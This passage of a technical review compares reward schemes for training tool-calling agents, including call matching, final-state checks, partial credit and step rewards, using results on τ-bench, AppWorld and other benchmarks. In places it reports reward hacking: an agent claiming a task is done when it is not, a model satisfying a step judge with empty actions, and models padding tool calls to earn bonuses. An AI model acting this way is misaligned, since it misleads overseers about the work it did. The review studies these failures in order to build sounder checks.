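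This kind of error can occur more often in longer tasks, because independent steps can come in any order and different tools can do the same job. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ToolRL's reward, it solved 24% of the four-call questions and none of those with five or six. They attribute these failures to the reward penalising valid alternatives, which fits with how erratically the reward changed during training. But something else probably went wrong in this run too, because the model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 33% before training to 0.4%, whereas Qian and colleagues' 7B model improved on them with the same reward.

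Other benchmarks also reject good work. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 attempts from four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%), which included both good attempts that were rejected and bad ones that were accepted. The four benchmarks use a mixture of call matching, state checks and language-model judges, so this error rate does not measure call matching alone.

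### Calls that run but don't finish the job

A developer can reward any call that runs, without comparing it to a reference. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, measured how closely running is related to succeeding. They tested existing models on benchmarks, without training any, and checked each call in order: whether the tool existed, whether the arguments fitted the schema, whether any value taken from an earlier result was still current, and whether the state allowed the action. A prefix (the first k calls of a run) counts as executable if all its calls pass.

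GPT-5.4 was tested in four set-ups on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a benchmark whose tools share a changing state. In one set-up, a second model call checked the agent's plan before it acted, and 94% of runs were executable from start to finish. No set-up completed more than 69% of the tasks, so at least a quarter of the runs with plan checking must have failed even though every call executed without fault.

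The most successful set-up followed an unchecked plan, and only 48% of its runs were fully executable. At least a fifth of its runs succeeded despite an invalid call, usually because the agent could try something else afterwards. A reward for clean execution would have penalised those runs. Rezaeian and colleagues want developers to report executability beside success, since an invalid call can do harm when it involves a payment or a scarce resource, but their results give little support for using executability in place of success.

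### Paying the model to use tools

Some rewards are even looser and give a bonus just for making a call. Much of the evidence comes from models that answer questions about images and can zoom in on part of the picture. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started with a 7B model that used its zoom tool in about 20% of rollouts and trained it on 1,200 questions about spatial relationships. The model received the bonus only if its final answer was also right.

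| Training | Rollouts using the tool at the end | Accuracy on 3DSRBench | Accuracy on CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool banned | 0% | 58.1% | not reported |
| Reward for the answer only | about 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Answer only, with a push for varied output | about 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |

The bonus raised tool use to 100%, but accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with the plain reward. On CV-Bench-3D, a broader test of depth perception, the model trained with the bonus scored below the 77.6% it had reached before training. A second experiment, with medical images and a wider set of tools, gave a similar result, with tools used in nearly every rollout and a gain of 0.9 points. With the bonus, the first model zoomed in about three times as often per question, but its crops overlapped just as much as before, so it was mostly looking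 at the same places again.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, also found that a bonus mainly changed how often models called the zoom tool, with no lasting improvement on questions they could not answer without it. They inspected 99 cases where a model trained without a bonus called the tool but still answered wrongly. The model zoomed in on the wrong region in 52 cases and misread the right region in 37. Zooming in on the wrong region is like entering the wrong payee, because the call is well formed but contains a wrong value.

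Removing the bonus doesn't guarantee sensible tool use. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), rewarding only the final answer raised a 7B model's tool calls from 2.2 to 6.8 turns per question. *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific images, instead learned from its first reward never to use its tools. Adding a bonus for the first call, with a declining score for further ones, fixed this. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a more selective reward, which deducts points for calls that a language model judges unnecessary. Necessary calls earn nothing extra, so the model has no reason to make extra calls.

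### How supporters of call rewards respond

Supporters of call rewards can accept most of these results and reply that they show flaws only in bad versions of the method. A good version compares values, gives correctness more weight than format, and penalises padding. ToolRL already does the first two. The conditional credit in *MATCH* is meant to prevent what its developers call credit leakage, where the arguments in a call to the wrong tool still earn reward. *Tool-R0* (2026) scales the score down when the model adds calls that are not in the reference.

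These repairs work against the faults they target, but none of them helps with the wrong payee in the first group, where the tool and call count are right and the value check has already deducted its point. Stricter value checks also reject more good calls unless the matcher handles defaults and equivalent forms, which Agarwal and colleagues had to account for by hand.

The more persuasive reply is to use call rewards as a first stage of training. *RODS* (2026), a method for training agents on multi-turn tasks, rewards only format and valid execution at first. In its second and third stages, the reward is the share of turns that the agent resolves. The format score in *Tool-R0* is similarly meant to give the model some signal before fully correct calls become common. Rewarding a wrong payment more than an unreadable output does little harm if a later stage gives the wrong payment no reward.

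It is less certain how much of what a model learns in the first stage lasts through the second. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded tool use in the first stage and only the answer in the second. In the second stage, the model still made three to five calls per question, while a model trained on answers alone made about one. The developers wanted this habit to last. But when their first stage rewarded any tool call, useful or not, the model made many redundant ones.

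## The case for rewarding only the final state

A final-state reward would correct the ranking in the payment example, where ToolRL's formula gave higher rewards to two wrong payments than to two right ones that left out the default currency. The right payments would earn 1 and the wrong ones 0, because the right person gets euros whether or not the call specifies the currency.

The main argument for rewarding only the final state is that most tasks have many good solutions. If a task needs five updates that don't depend on one another, an agent can make them in any of 120 orders, with any number of lookups in between. A final-state check accepts all of these sequences without anyone having to list them.

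An agent can also correct its own mistakes. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent asked to add a task to the "Front end" board of a project planner. The agent writes "Front End", the tool returns a message that no such board exists but "Front end" does, and the agent repeats the call with the right name, which puts the task where the user wanted it. A matcher that penalises extra calls would lower this attempt's score for an error that had no effect. The agents that Rezaeian and colleagues tested also often recovered from invalid calls.

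Rewarding the final state also fits the user's request, which was for a result. An agent can report that it has moved a meeting when it hasn't, and the only way to find out is to check the calendar. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) presents ThinkingBox, a Microsoft benchmark that grades agents on the records they leave rather than on what they write.

The argument is weaker when it matters how the agent reaches the final state. If a shop's rules require the agent to ask a customer before cancelling an order, an agent that cancels without asking can still leave the database in the right state. A slow, expensive attempt also earns the same reward as a quick one.

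### How to build a final-state check

The check needs a sandbox that a program can reset and a reference solution that completes the task. It then takes four steps:

1. The program loads the same starting data into two copies of the sandbox, so that every attempt begins with the same calendar.
2. The agent works on the first copy until it stops or runs out of turns.
3. The program replays the reference solution on the second copy. The data it leaves there are the goal state.
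4. The program compares the two copies, ignoring fields such as timestamps that can differ for reasons unrelated to the task.

Unlike a reference call, the reference solution here specifies only the final data, which the agent can reach through any calls. In the calendar example, the attempt that used `shift_event` therefore passes, and the attempt that also created a duplicate review fails. The attempt that omitted `notify` passes if the sandbox stores only events. If the sandbox also stores outgoing messages, the final state lacks the message to Dana and the attempt correctly fails.

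Before using a checker, developers can test it with attempts whose verdict they already know. *Anchor* (2026) describes two such tests on 300 tasks in the business software Odoo. One replays the reference solution to catch checkers that reject it, and this earned full reward on every task. The other does nothing, to catch tasks that start out solved, and this earned zero on every task. Neither test covers attempts in which an agent does part of the work or does it wrongly.

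Some tasks in *Anchor* require the agent to spend as little as possible, but the agent can edit the price on a purchase order. The checker therefore calculates spending from the vendors' own offers instead of the stored price, so the agent gains nothing by entering a low price.

### WorkBench compares whole databases

WorkBench simulates an office with five databases that cover calendar events, emails, website visits, customers and projects. Its 690 tasks come from 69 templates, and each template has a matching function that computes the correct final data. The agent succeeds if all five databases match the expected ones.

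Comparing whole databases works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, and the WorkBench tasks are worded to ensure this. One asks for a meeting "at the earliest free time tomorrow". If the user had asked for any free time tomorrow, several calendars would be correct and the comparison would reject all but one. This is a milder form of the problem with reference calls.

GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks when it had all 26 tools, and 49% when it had only the tools for the relevant area. These scores are slightly inflated because 18% of the tasks require no change (for example, cancelling the meetings on a day that has none), so an agent that did nothing would pass them.

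Styles and colleagues also counted side effects, meaning attempts that changed the data in a way that did not match the expected outcome. GPT-4 failed 77% of the customer-database tasks but made a wrong change in only 6%. On website analytics it failed 61% and made a wrong change in 54%. A reward of 0 or 1 treats a failure that leaves the data unchanged the same as one that makes a wrong change, although a user would much rather an agent gave up than emailed the wrong person.

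### τ-bench adds the reply to the customer

In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It follows a written policy and talks to a customer played by another language model. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, score each conversation as

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the goal state, and r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contain the required information, such as how many shirts are in stock. Both are otherwise 0, so the agent has to get both right. The text requirement covers something that a database comparison cannot, because answering a question changes no records.

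In the original τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues require the final database to be "identical to the unique ground truth outcome database", so an agent that returns the right shirt and also cancels an unrelated order fails. This contradicts the claim in *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) that τ-bench "checks only the target state" and does not detect unrelated changes.

Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, describe the same comparison. They reused 18 of the retail tasks and added to each reference solution the lookups that its changes depended on. When they replayed these longer solutions on a clean database, they got the original final-state hash every time. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and two databases with the same hash are almost certainly identical. The extra lookups did not change the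 result, which also illustrates why final-state checks tolerate different paths.

Pysklo and colleagues add a list of the individual changes an agent made. τ-bench gives a zero both to an agent that did nothing and to one that finished the job but altered an unrelated order, whereas the list shows which of the two happened.

### AppWorld tests the changes one by one

AppWorld, also from 2024, simulates everyday apps such as Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. According to *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), it has 9 apps with 457 functions, about 100 simulated users and 735 tasks. The agent writes short Python programs that call the apps. AppWorld then runs unit tests, small programs that each check one condition, instead of comparing the result with a complete goal state.

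Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, explains the tests for one task, in which the agent sends Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. One test checks which database tables changed. Others check that the agent neither edited nor deleted any existing request, and that each new request has the right amount for its receiver. The agent's final answer has to be right too. Similar tests for the calendar task might look like this:

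```python
assert changed_tables(before, after) == {"events", "messages"}
assert after.events["evt_17"].start == "2026-12-10T16:00"
assert others(after.events, "evt_17") == others(before.events, "evt_17")
assert receivers(new_messages(before, after)) == ["dana"]
```

Unit tests can accept several right outcomes. If the user had asked for any free hour after 3 pm, the second line could check for a range of times. But the author has to think of every condition. Without the third line, the duplicate review would pass.

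Abrich altered correct solutions to 48 tasks to test how well AppWorld's tests detect unfinished or wrong work. Some runs left out the last change or wrote a wrong value, and others claimed success without doing anything. The tests rejected all 168 of these runs, but they accepted duplicate records on two of the 16 templates in the audit. Abrich chose the alterations by hand after reading the tests, so the result doesn't show how often the tests would accept unfinished or wrong work from real agents.

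The same audit covered WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in business software. Of 93 runs with planted omissions or errors, 9 passed, and all 9 passes were correct because the field the agent skipped already had the right default value. The syntax-tree matcher in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues rejected calls with this kind of omission.

### From a check to a training reward

A developer can use either the overall verdict or the individual tests as the reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) both train on AppWorld using the fraction of tests an attempt passes as the reward, but count only full passes at evaluation.

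Rewarding an agent for the fraction of tests it passes brings back some of the problems of partial credit. On the four calendar tests above, moving Omar's review passes one test, omitting `notify` passes two, the duplicate passes three (assuming the new event sends no message), and `shift_event` passes all four. Under GRPO, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The correct attempt gains most, but training also reinforces the duplicate. An all-or-nothing reward would give the duplicate an advantage of −0.58.

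In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on τ-bench with an all-or-nothing reward. An attempt earns 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, with no credit for format, tool names or calls that run. They give two reasons for this choice. The model can try different approaches, because the reward doesn't depend on the course of the conversation or the sequence of calls. It also can't collect reward just by perfecting the form of its calls. They suspect, too, that more complicated rewards discourage trial and error. However, the second reason applies only to tricks with form, and a model could still exploit a gap in the state check.

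Training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2,000 synthetic conversations, to teach the models the basics of using tools. Reinforcement learning followed on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o played the customer, the tools worked on a live database, and each conversation could last up to 30 turns. GRPO compared eight attempts at each task. The models learned only from the tokens they wrote, not from the customer's messages or the tools' output.

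Zhao and colleagues also removed τ-bench's text requirement because they found it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent that fixed the order but forgot to tell the customer about the stock therefore earned full reward. How much this matters depends on the model. Hsu and Lu used much stronger models, and only 10 of their 252 trials with a text requirement failed on the text after passing the database check.

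The table gives success rates in percent for three sizes of the Qwen3 model. τ² is a later version of τ-bench, and in its telecom tasks the customer also has tools. ACEBench Agent is another test of multi-step tool use.

| Model and stage | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline | τ² telecom | BFCL multi-turn | ACEBench Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 40.0 | 11.0 | 19.1 | 11.8 | 39.2 |
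| 8B, fine-tuned | 36.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 15.4 | 45.9 |
| 8B, final-state reward | 56.5 | 29.5 | 21.8 | 14.6 | 53.3 |
| 14B, untrained | 46.9 | 13.0 | 29.9 | 17.6 | 60.0 |
| 14B, fine-tuned | 50.8 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 70.0 |
| 14B, final-state reward | 65.9 | 42.0 | 33.4 | 25.3 | 78.3 |
| 32B, untrained | 47.6 | 18.5 | 24.8 | 19.6 | 72.5 |
| 32B, fine-tuned | 58.9 | 36.0 | 19.3 | 26.0 | 76.6 |
| 32B, final-state reward | 72.6 | 46.5 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 82.5 |

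The first two columns show the largest gains, but they probably measure performance on the training tasks, since 115 and 50 are the sizes of the complete retail and airline sets. The airline set is also poorly suited to training, because 24 of its 50 tasks have known errors in grading or specification, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page from Princeton University.

The telecom tasks are a fairer test, because the models had never trained in that field. Reinforcement learning raised all three models' scores on these tasks by 9 to 13 points. But most of that gain made up for points lost in fine-tuning, and the finished models scored only about 3 points higher than the untrained ones.

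Zhao and colleagues also trained the 32B model with the final-state reward alone, skipping the fine-tuning, which isolates the effect of the reward. On τ², the model's score rose from 50.2% to 61.6% in retail and from 23.5% to 41.0% in airline. Its BFCL multi-turn score barely changed, going from 19.6% to 19.3%. So the model learned to complete customer-service tasks from the reward without any reference calls to imitate, but the improvement on BFCL depended on the worked examples. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a model with call rewards on the same tasks, so the study doesn't show whether such a reward would have done better or worse.

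### Scores by late 2026

In 2024, Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o solved 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 35.2% of its airline tasks. By August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% on retail, although it is unclear from the site whether that score is for the original tasks or those of τ². Telecom scores have changed the most. GPT-4.1 scored 38.9% in tests by Zhao and colleagues, while LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

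Progress has been less even for other models. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* gives October 2026 results for Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. It scored 94.7% on the telecom tasks, 76.7% on airline and 69.9% on retail. The retail score is barely above the 67.3% that the 32B model reached on τ² retail after both stages of training. On the banking tasks of the newer τ³, Kolibri-1 scored 38.1%. The leaderboards don't record which rewards the developers used, so the rise in scores is not evidence for final-state training in particular.

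An agent with a high average score can also be inconsistent, succeeding at a task on one attempt and failing on the next. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. In retail, GPT-4o's score for eight attempts was below 25%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would succeed in all eight attempts 43% of the time, and in all twenty, the number ThinkingBox uses, 12% of the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability, which they define to include consistency between attempts, had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases.

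## Whether a final-state reward gives too little signal to learn from

With a final-state reward, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and training discourages the good calls in a failed attempt along with the bad ones, as it did with the duplicate in the calendar example. Both problems get worse on long tasks, where full successes are rarer and one reward may have to cover forty tool calls.

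Critics therefore want partial rewards, either for how much of the task the agent finished or for individual steps. Step rewards are meant to solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which steps caused a result. Critics cite ToolRL's gains from fine-grained credit as evidence. Defenders of the final-state reward reply that partial rewards teach the wrong thing, because a model can raise its partial score without finishing more tasks. If successes are too rare, they would rather give the model more attempts at each task.

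### How many attempts a hard task needs

Bay and Yearick's formula gives the chance that every attempt in a group earns the same reward. The chance that n attempts, each with success probability p, include both successes and failures is the remainder:

$$P_{\text{sig}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

*Explore More, Drift Less* uses the term "signal coverage" for the probability that a group of attempts at a task includes both a success and a failure. If the task has a 5% success rate, the probability that eight attempts all fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the probability that they all succeed is negligible, so the coverage is about 34%. With 32 attempts, the probability that all fail drops to about 19%, and the coverage rises to about 81%.

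| Success rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 95% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |

The last row matches the 5% row because the formula is symmetric, so the model learns as rarely from a task it nearly always completes as from one it nearly always fails.

For small p, a developer who wants coverage τ needs roughly

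$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. For 80% coverage that means 32 attempts at a 5% success rate, but about 160 at 1%. The developer has to estimate p from a trial run, and small trials can't tell these cases apart. Twenty attempts without a success are quite likely at either rate.

Even a mixed group can be a poor teacher. If k of n attempts succeed, the mean reward is k/n and the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n, so GRPO's advantages are

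$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

When only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The update then depends heavily on that one attempt, which may have succeeded partly by luck. If the attempt began with six pointless lookups, training reinforces them as strongly as the call that completed the task.

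A larger group gives a lone success even more weight (+5.57 among 32 attempts), but a smaller share of mixed groups contain only one success. At a 5% success rate, that share falls from 83% for groups of eight to 40% for groups of 32, which is an improvement but still high.

### LOOP left out the hardest tasks

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), an early attempt to train on AppWorld, left the hardest of the benchmark's three difficulty levels out of training because including it made the model worse. The paper introduced LOOP, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group. It used LOOP to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with six attempts per task and the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The model reached 71.3% on the ordinary test set and 45.7% on the "challenge" set, which includes apps it never saw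 in training. Dividing the difference in reward by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, lowered the score by 9 points.

*Explore More, Drift Less* attributes the trouble with hard tasks to small groups of attempts, in which successes are rare and erratic. This can't be the whole explanation, because the coverage formula assumes a reward of 0 or 1. LOOP's reward was the fraction of tests passed, so failed attempts could still earn different rewards. Perhaps training reinforced whichever failed attempt passed the most tests, as in the group of wrong payments.

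### CANOPY's recipe

CANOPY, the method that *Explore More, Drift Less* presented in September 2026, keeps the hardest tasks and uses only the final outcome. For a task with M unit tests, let pass(uⱼ) be 1 if the attempt passes test j and 0 otherwise. The sparse reward and the pass-fraction reward (which the paper calls dense) are

$$r^{\text{sparse}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{pass}(u_j) = M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r^{\text{dense}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{pass}(u_j)$$

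The developers started from Qwen3-14B, without fine-tuning it on worked examples. At every training step, the model made 32 attempts at each of AppWorld's 90 training tasks, or 2,880 attempts. Each attempt could last up to 50 turns and 32,000 tokens, with no separate limit on how much the model wrote in one turn. The main run took 90 steps, nearly 260,000 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours.

The rest of the recipe is meant to keep the model from narrowing its behaviour as it repeats the same 90 tasks. The developers updated the model once per batch and then collected new attempts, so it never learned from attempts by an older version of itself. They added a small KL penalty for drifting from the base model. They also gave every token the model wrote equal weight across the batch. The usual alternative averages within each attempt first, which gives less weight to each token in long attempts,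 including those where the agent recovers from a mistake.

For testing, they doubled the limit to 100 turns and raised the token limit to 61,000.

| Model and turn limit | Ordinary test set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-14B, 100 turns | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| CANOPY, 50 turns, average of four runs | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| CANOPY, 100 turns, average of four runs | 83.2% | 66.1% |
| CANOPY, 100 turns, leaderboard run | 86.9% | 67.6% |

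The leaderboard run took first place in February 2026. LOOP's entry on the same leaderboard scored 72.6% and 47.2%, using a model more than twice as large. A small model can evidently learn long tasks from a reward of 0 or 1, although the two methods differ in too many ways to show that the reward caused the better result.

### What the ablations separate

The developers then retrained the model six times, changing one setting each time. The scores are for the ordinary test set with the 50-turn limit.

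| Change to the recipe | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | |
| Pass-fraction reward | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | −17.4 |

Switching to partial credit made the least difference, 1.8 points, which the developers treat as suggestive because they did only one training run per setting. The small gap makes sense because by the end of training the model passed nearly every test on the training tasks, and an attempt that passes every test earns 1 under both rewards. Leaving out the hardest tasks had helped LOOP, but it lowered CANOPY's score by 6 points. These tasks were the last on which the model's attempts still had different outcomes.

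The 16-point loss from smaller groups is uncertain evidence for the coverage argument, because the model with eight attempts per task also trained on only a quarter as many attempts in total. The developers call a comparison with equal computing the most important open check on their claim. Arithmetic suggests that this comparison could favor either group size. At a 5% success rate, 32 attempts at one task produce a mixed group 81% of the time, while the same 32 attempts divided among four such tasks produce 1.35 mixed groups on average. Large groups make most sense when tasks are scarce, as in AppWorld, which has 90.

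The developers also didn't try partial credit with eight attempts per task, where it should help most. Their results show that a developer who can run 32 attempts per task doesn't need partial credit on AppWorld. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, from November 2026, still gives partial credit through the pass fraction, but it allows only 30 turns in training. A lower turn limit leaves more attempts unfinished, which makes partial credit more useful.

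The training software mattered at least as much as the reward. Silent data corruption stalled similar runs near 47% until the developers stabilised their AppWorld servers, after which comparable recipes reached 73% to 74%. A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't distinguish a server crash from a failed attempt, so CANOPY discards attempts ended by a server fault but still gives zero to an agent that crashes its own program.

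### Partial credit when every attempt fails

*T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, describes the situation CANOPY avoids. Many of its training tasks were too hard for the model to finish, so complete successes were too rare to teach it anything. Its developers switched to rewarding each attempt by the number of checks it passed. This requires tasks with enough separate checks, which another dataset they considered lacked.

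*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, on multi-turn agent tasks with four or five training runs per reward.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Success or failure only | 0.484 |
| Partial credit, the same for every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial credit with three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) | 0.560 |
| Partial credit concentrated on particular turns | 0.510 |
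| Concentrated credit, with the turns shuffled | 0.513 |

Training with a success-or-failure reward made the model worse in four of five runs, while training with partial credit improved it in four of five. Three levels of credit worked almost as well as a fine scale, so the gain apparently came from simply giving different rewards to attempts that would otherwise all have earned zero.

The last two rows weaken the case for step rewards. Concentrating the credit on particular turns removed the gain, whether the credit went to the intended turns or to shuffled ones. In this experiment, partial credit helped with the shortage of successes but didn't solve the credit assignment problem.

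### Credit for good steps in failed attempts

Other researchers have had more success with step rewards. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, give the example of a model asked to name a French nobleman's paternal grandfather. It sensibly searches for the man's father first, but then gives the father's name as its answer. An outcome reward penalises the correct search along with the wrong answer.

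To fix this, they trained a separate model with 3 billion parameters to score each call. The larger DeepSeek-R1 labelled the calls in 10,000 attempts at search questions, counting a call as good only if it was necessary and well made. During reinforcement learning, the small model's scores supplemented the reward for the right answer, with a weight of 0.01 in GRPO.

| Model and task | Answer reward only | With call scores |
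|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, search questions | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, search questions | 46.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, maths with code | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, maths with code | 52.2% | 53.7% |

The gains are small, but they appeared with both model sizes, both kinds of task, and also with PPO, an older training algorithm. When all the call scores in a group were normalised together, the model learned to make fewer calls. Comparing calls only with others at the same turn worked better (42.5% against 41.2% in one test). These tasks allow at most five searches or three pieces of code, and none involves changing a database, so the results are weak evidence about forty-call tasks.

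Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, worked on much longer tasks in software engineering and terminal use. Their agent first writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a bug or testing a repair. A language model turns the plan into conditions in the formal language Lean and assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage. Programs check the conditions where they can, and a language model judges the rest. The reward for a step then depends on the final outcome and on whether its stage achieved its goal:

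| Final outcome | Stage achieved its goal | Stage missed its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Any step in a successful attempt normally scores higher than any step in a failed one. The exception is a step that does no work, such as running the same command three times in a row, which gets −1 or less even if the attempt succeeds.

The stage rewards apply only to groups in which no attempt succeeded or at least 75% did, which is where the coverage formula predicts a weak signal. All other groups use the outcome alone. In a group where every attempt failed, though, keeping the stage rewards small doesn't limit the effect of misjudging a stage, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of the gap between rewards, as it did with the wrong payments.

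Wang and colleagues compared this reward with outcome-only GRPO on Qwen3.5-9B, with 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks per step. On software engineering, the outcome-only model improved for about 15 steps, then fell back to near its starting level by step 20. The model with stage rewards improved throughout and reached 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, after 30 steps. In longer training runs, the 9B model rose from 44.0% to 64.2% on this benchmark and a 27B model from 83.0% to 84.2%. On TerminalBench 2.1, which tests the final state of the computer, the 27B model rose from 69.6% to 77.3%. The longer runs had no outcome-only counterpart, so the evidence for the effect of the reward comes only from the 30-step comparison and a similar 80-step one on terminal tasks.

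The collapse of the outcome-only model wasn't inevitable. CANOPY also trained Qwen3.5-9B on software tasks from the same collection, with 16 attempts per task and almost entirely outcome-based rewards. Over 260 steps, the model rose from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The two projects' scores aren't comparable because they used different agent software, but CANOPY's run remained stable while the other collapsed. CANOPY also used four times as many tasks per step, among other differences.

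Step rewards also gave the model something new to exploit. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for empty actions, the score after 30 steps fell from 56.0% to 49.4%, because the model had learned to satisfy the judge with empty actions such as rereading files and printing fixed messages. Judging each attempt also requires a strong language model, and a later review by another model found errors in about 5% of the stage verdicts.

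Two other methods also improved results by crediting individual actions. *FLARE* (2026) trained coding agents using a model's judgments of each step. With the same number of attempts, it beat an outcome-only reward on four benchmarks, including by 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a graph of the states that different attempts pass through, rather than a judge, to work out which actions helped. It beat ordinary GRPO on AppWorld and, by wider margins, on simulated shopping and household tasks.

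### When step rewards make a model worse

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) report a failure of step rewards. They trained models on τ-bench's airline tasks, with four attempts per task, and tested them on the airline tasks of τ². Their first set of step rewards gave a call 1 for matching a reference action, between 0.5 and 1 for a partial match, 0.3 for a lookup and 0.1 for any other change to the database. Errors and repeated calls received a small penalty.

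The table shows results for a 30B model. The last column gives the share of tasks that the model solved in all four trials.

| Reward | Training steps | Success rate | All four trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 58.0% | not reported |
| Final state only, ordinary GRPO | 480 | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Final state only, per-turn GRPO | 60 | 68.0% | 44.0% |
| First set of step rewards | 187 | 54.0% | 28.0% |
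| Calibrated step rewards | not reported | 69.5% | 53.0% |

Training with the first step rewards gave a score 14 points lower than the better of the two final-state runs. It also lowered a 4B model's score from 63.8% to 57.3%.

Rewarding lookups did not help separate successful attempts from failed ones, because lookups were equally common in both. Per-turn GRPO adds the advantage from each turn's own reward to the advantage from the final outcome. A lookup gained about 0.05 from its own reward, but the outcome brought the average total down to −0.65, so the combined signal discouraged lookups on average. Database changes that matched no reference action earned a reward of 0.1, although 98.5% of them occurred in failed attempts.

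The remedy, Iterative Reward Calibration, sets rewards by measurement instead of intuition. The developer collects a batch of attempts, sorts their turns into categories (lookups, exact matches, errors and so on) and computes how strongly each category correlates with success. Categories with almost no correlation get a reward of zero, and the others get rewards proportional to their correlation. The developer then computes the advantages, checks that they push each category in the intended direction, and repeats the process if they don't. Two or three rounds were enough. Modecrua and colleagues set the reward for lookups to 0 and the reward for unmatched changes to −0.1, and left the other values unchanged.

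They also changed how the outcome reaches earlier turns. For turn k of K in attempt i, the advantage becomes

$$A_{i,k} = \operatorname{GN}\!\left(\sum_{l=k}^{K-1} 0.9^{\,l-k}\, r_{i,l} + 0.9^{\,K-k}\, o_i\right) + 0.3\,A_i^{O}$$

where r is the reward for a turn, o is the final outcome and GN stands for normalising within the group. A_i^O is GRPO's usual advantage for the outcome. The outcome loses 10% of its weight with each turn between it and the call, so a result twenty turns later counts for about 12% inside the brackets. The last term keeps a weaker version of the outcome signal for every turn.

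Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to the lower learning rate in the run with step rewards, which leaves about 4 points for the rewards. These results therefore don't show that step rewards ruin training. With the final-state reward, the model from the 480-step run also scored 54.0%. Training length may matter as much as the reward, since the 4B model's performance with a final-state reward declined sharply after step 70.

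The evidence for calibration is also weak. Its 1.5-point lead over the final-state reward is a difference of three test conversations out of 200. In the two 4B runs that used the same learning rate, KL penalty and number of steps, the final-state reward did slightly better (64.6% against 62.0%). The increase from 44% to 53% in tasks solved on all four attempts is more encouraging, but it comes from only 50 tasks.

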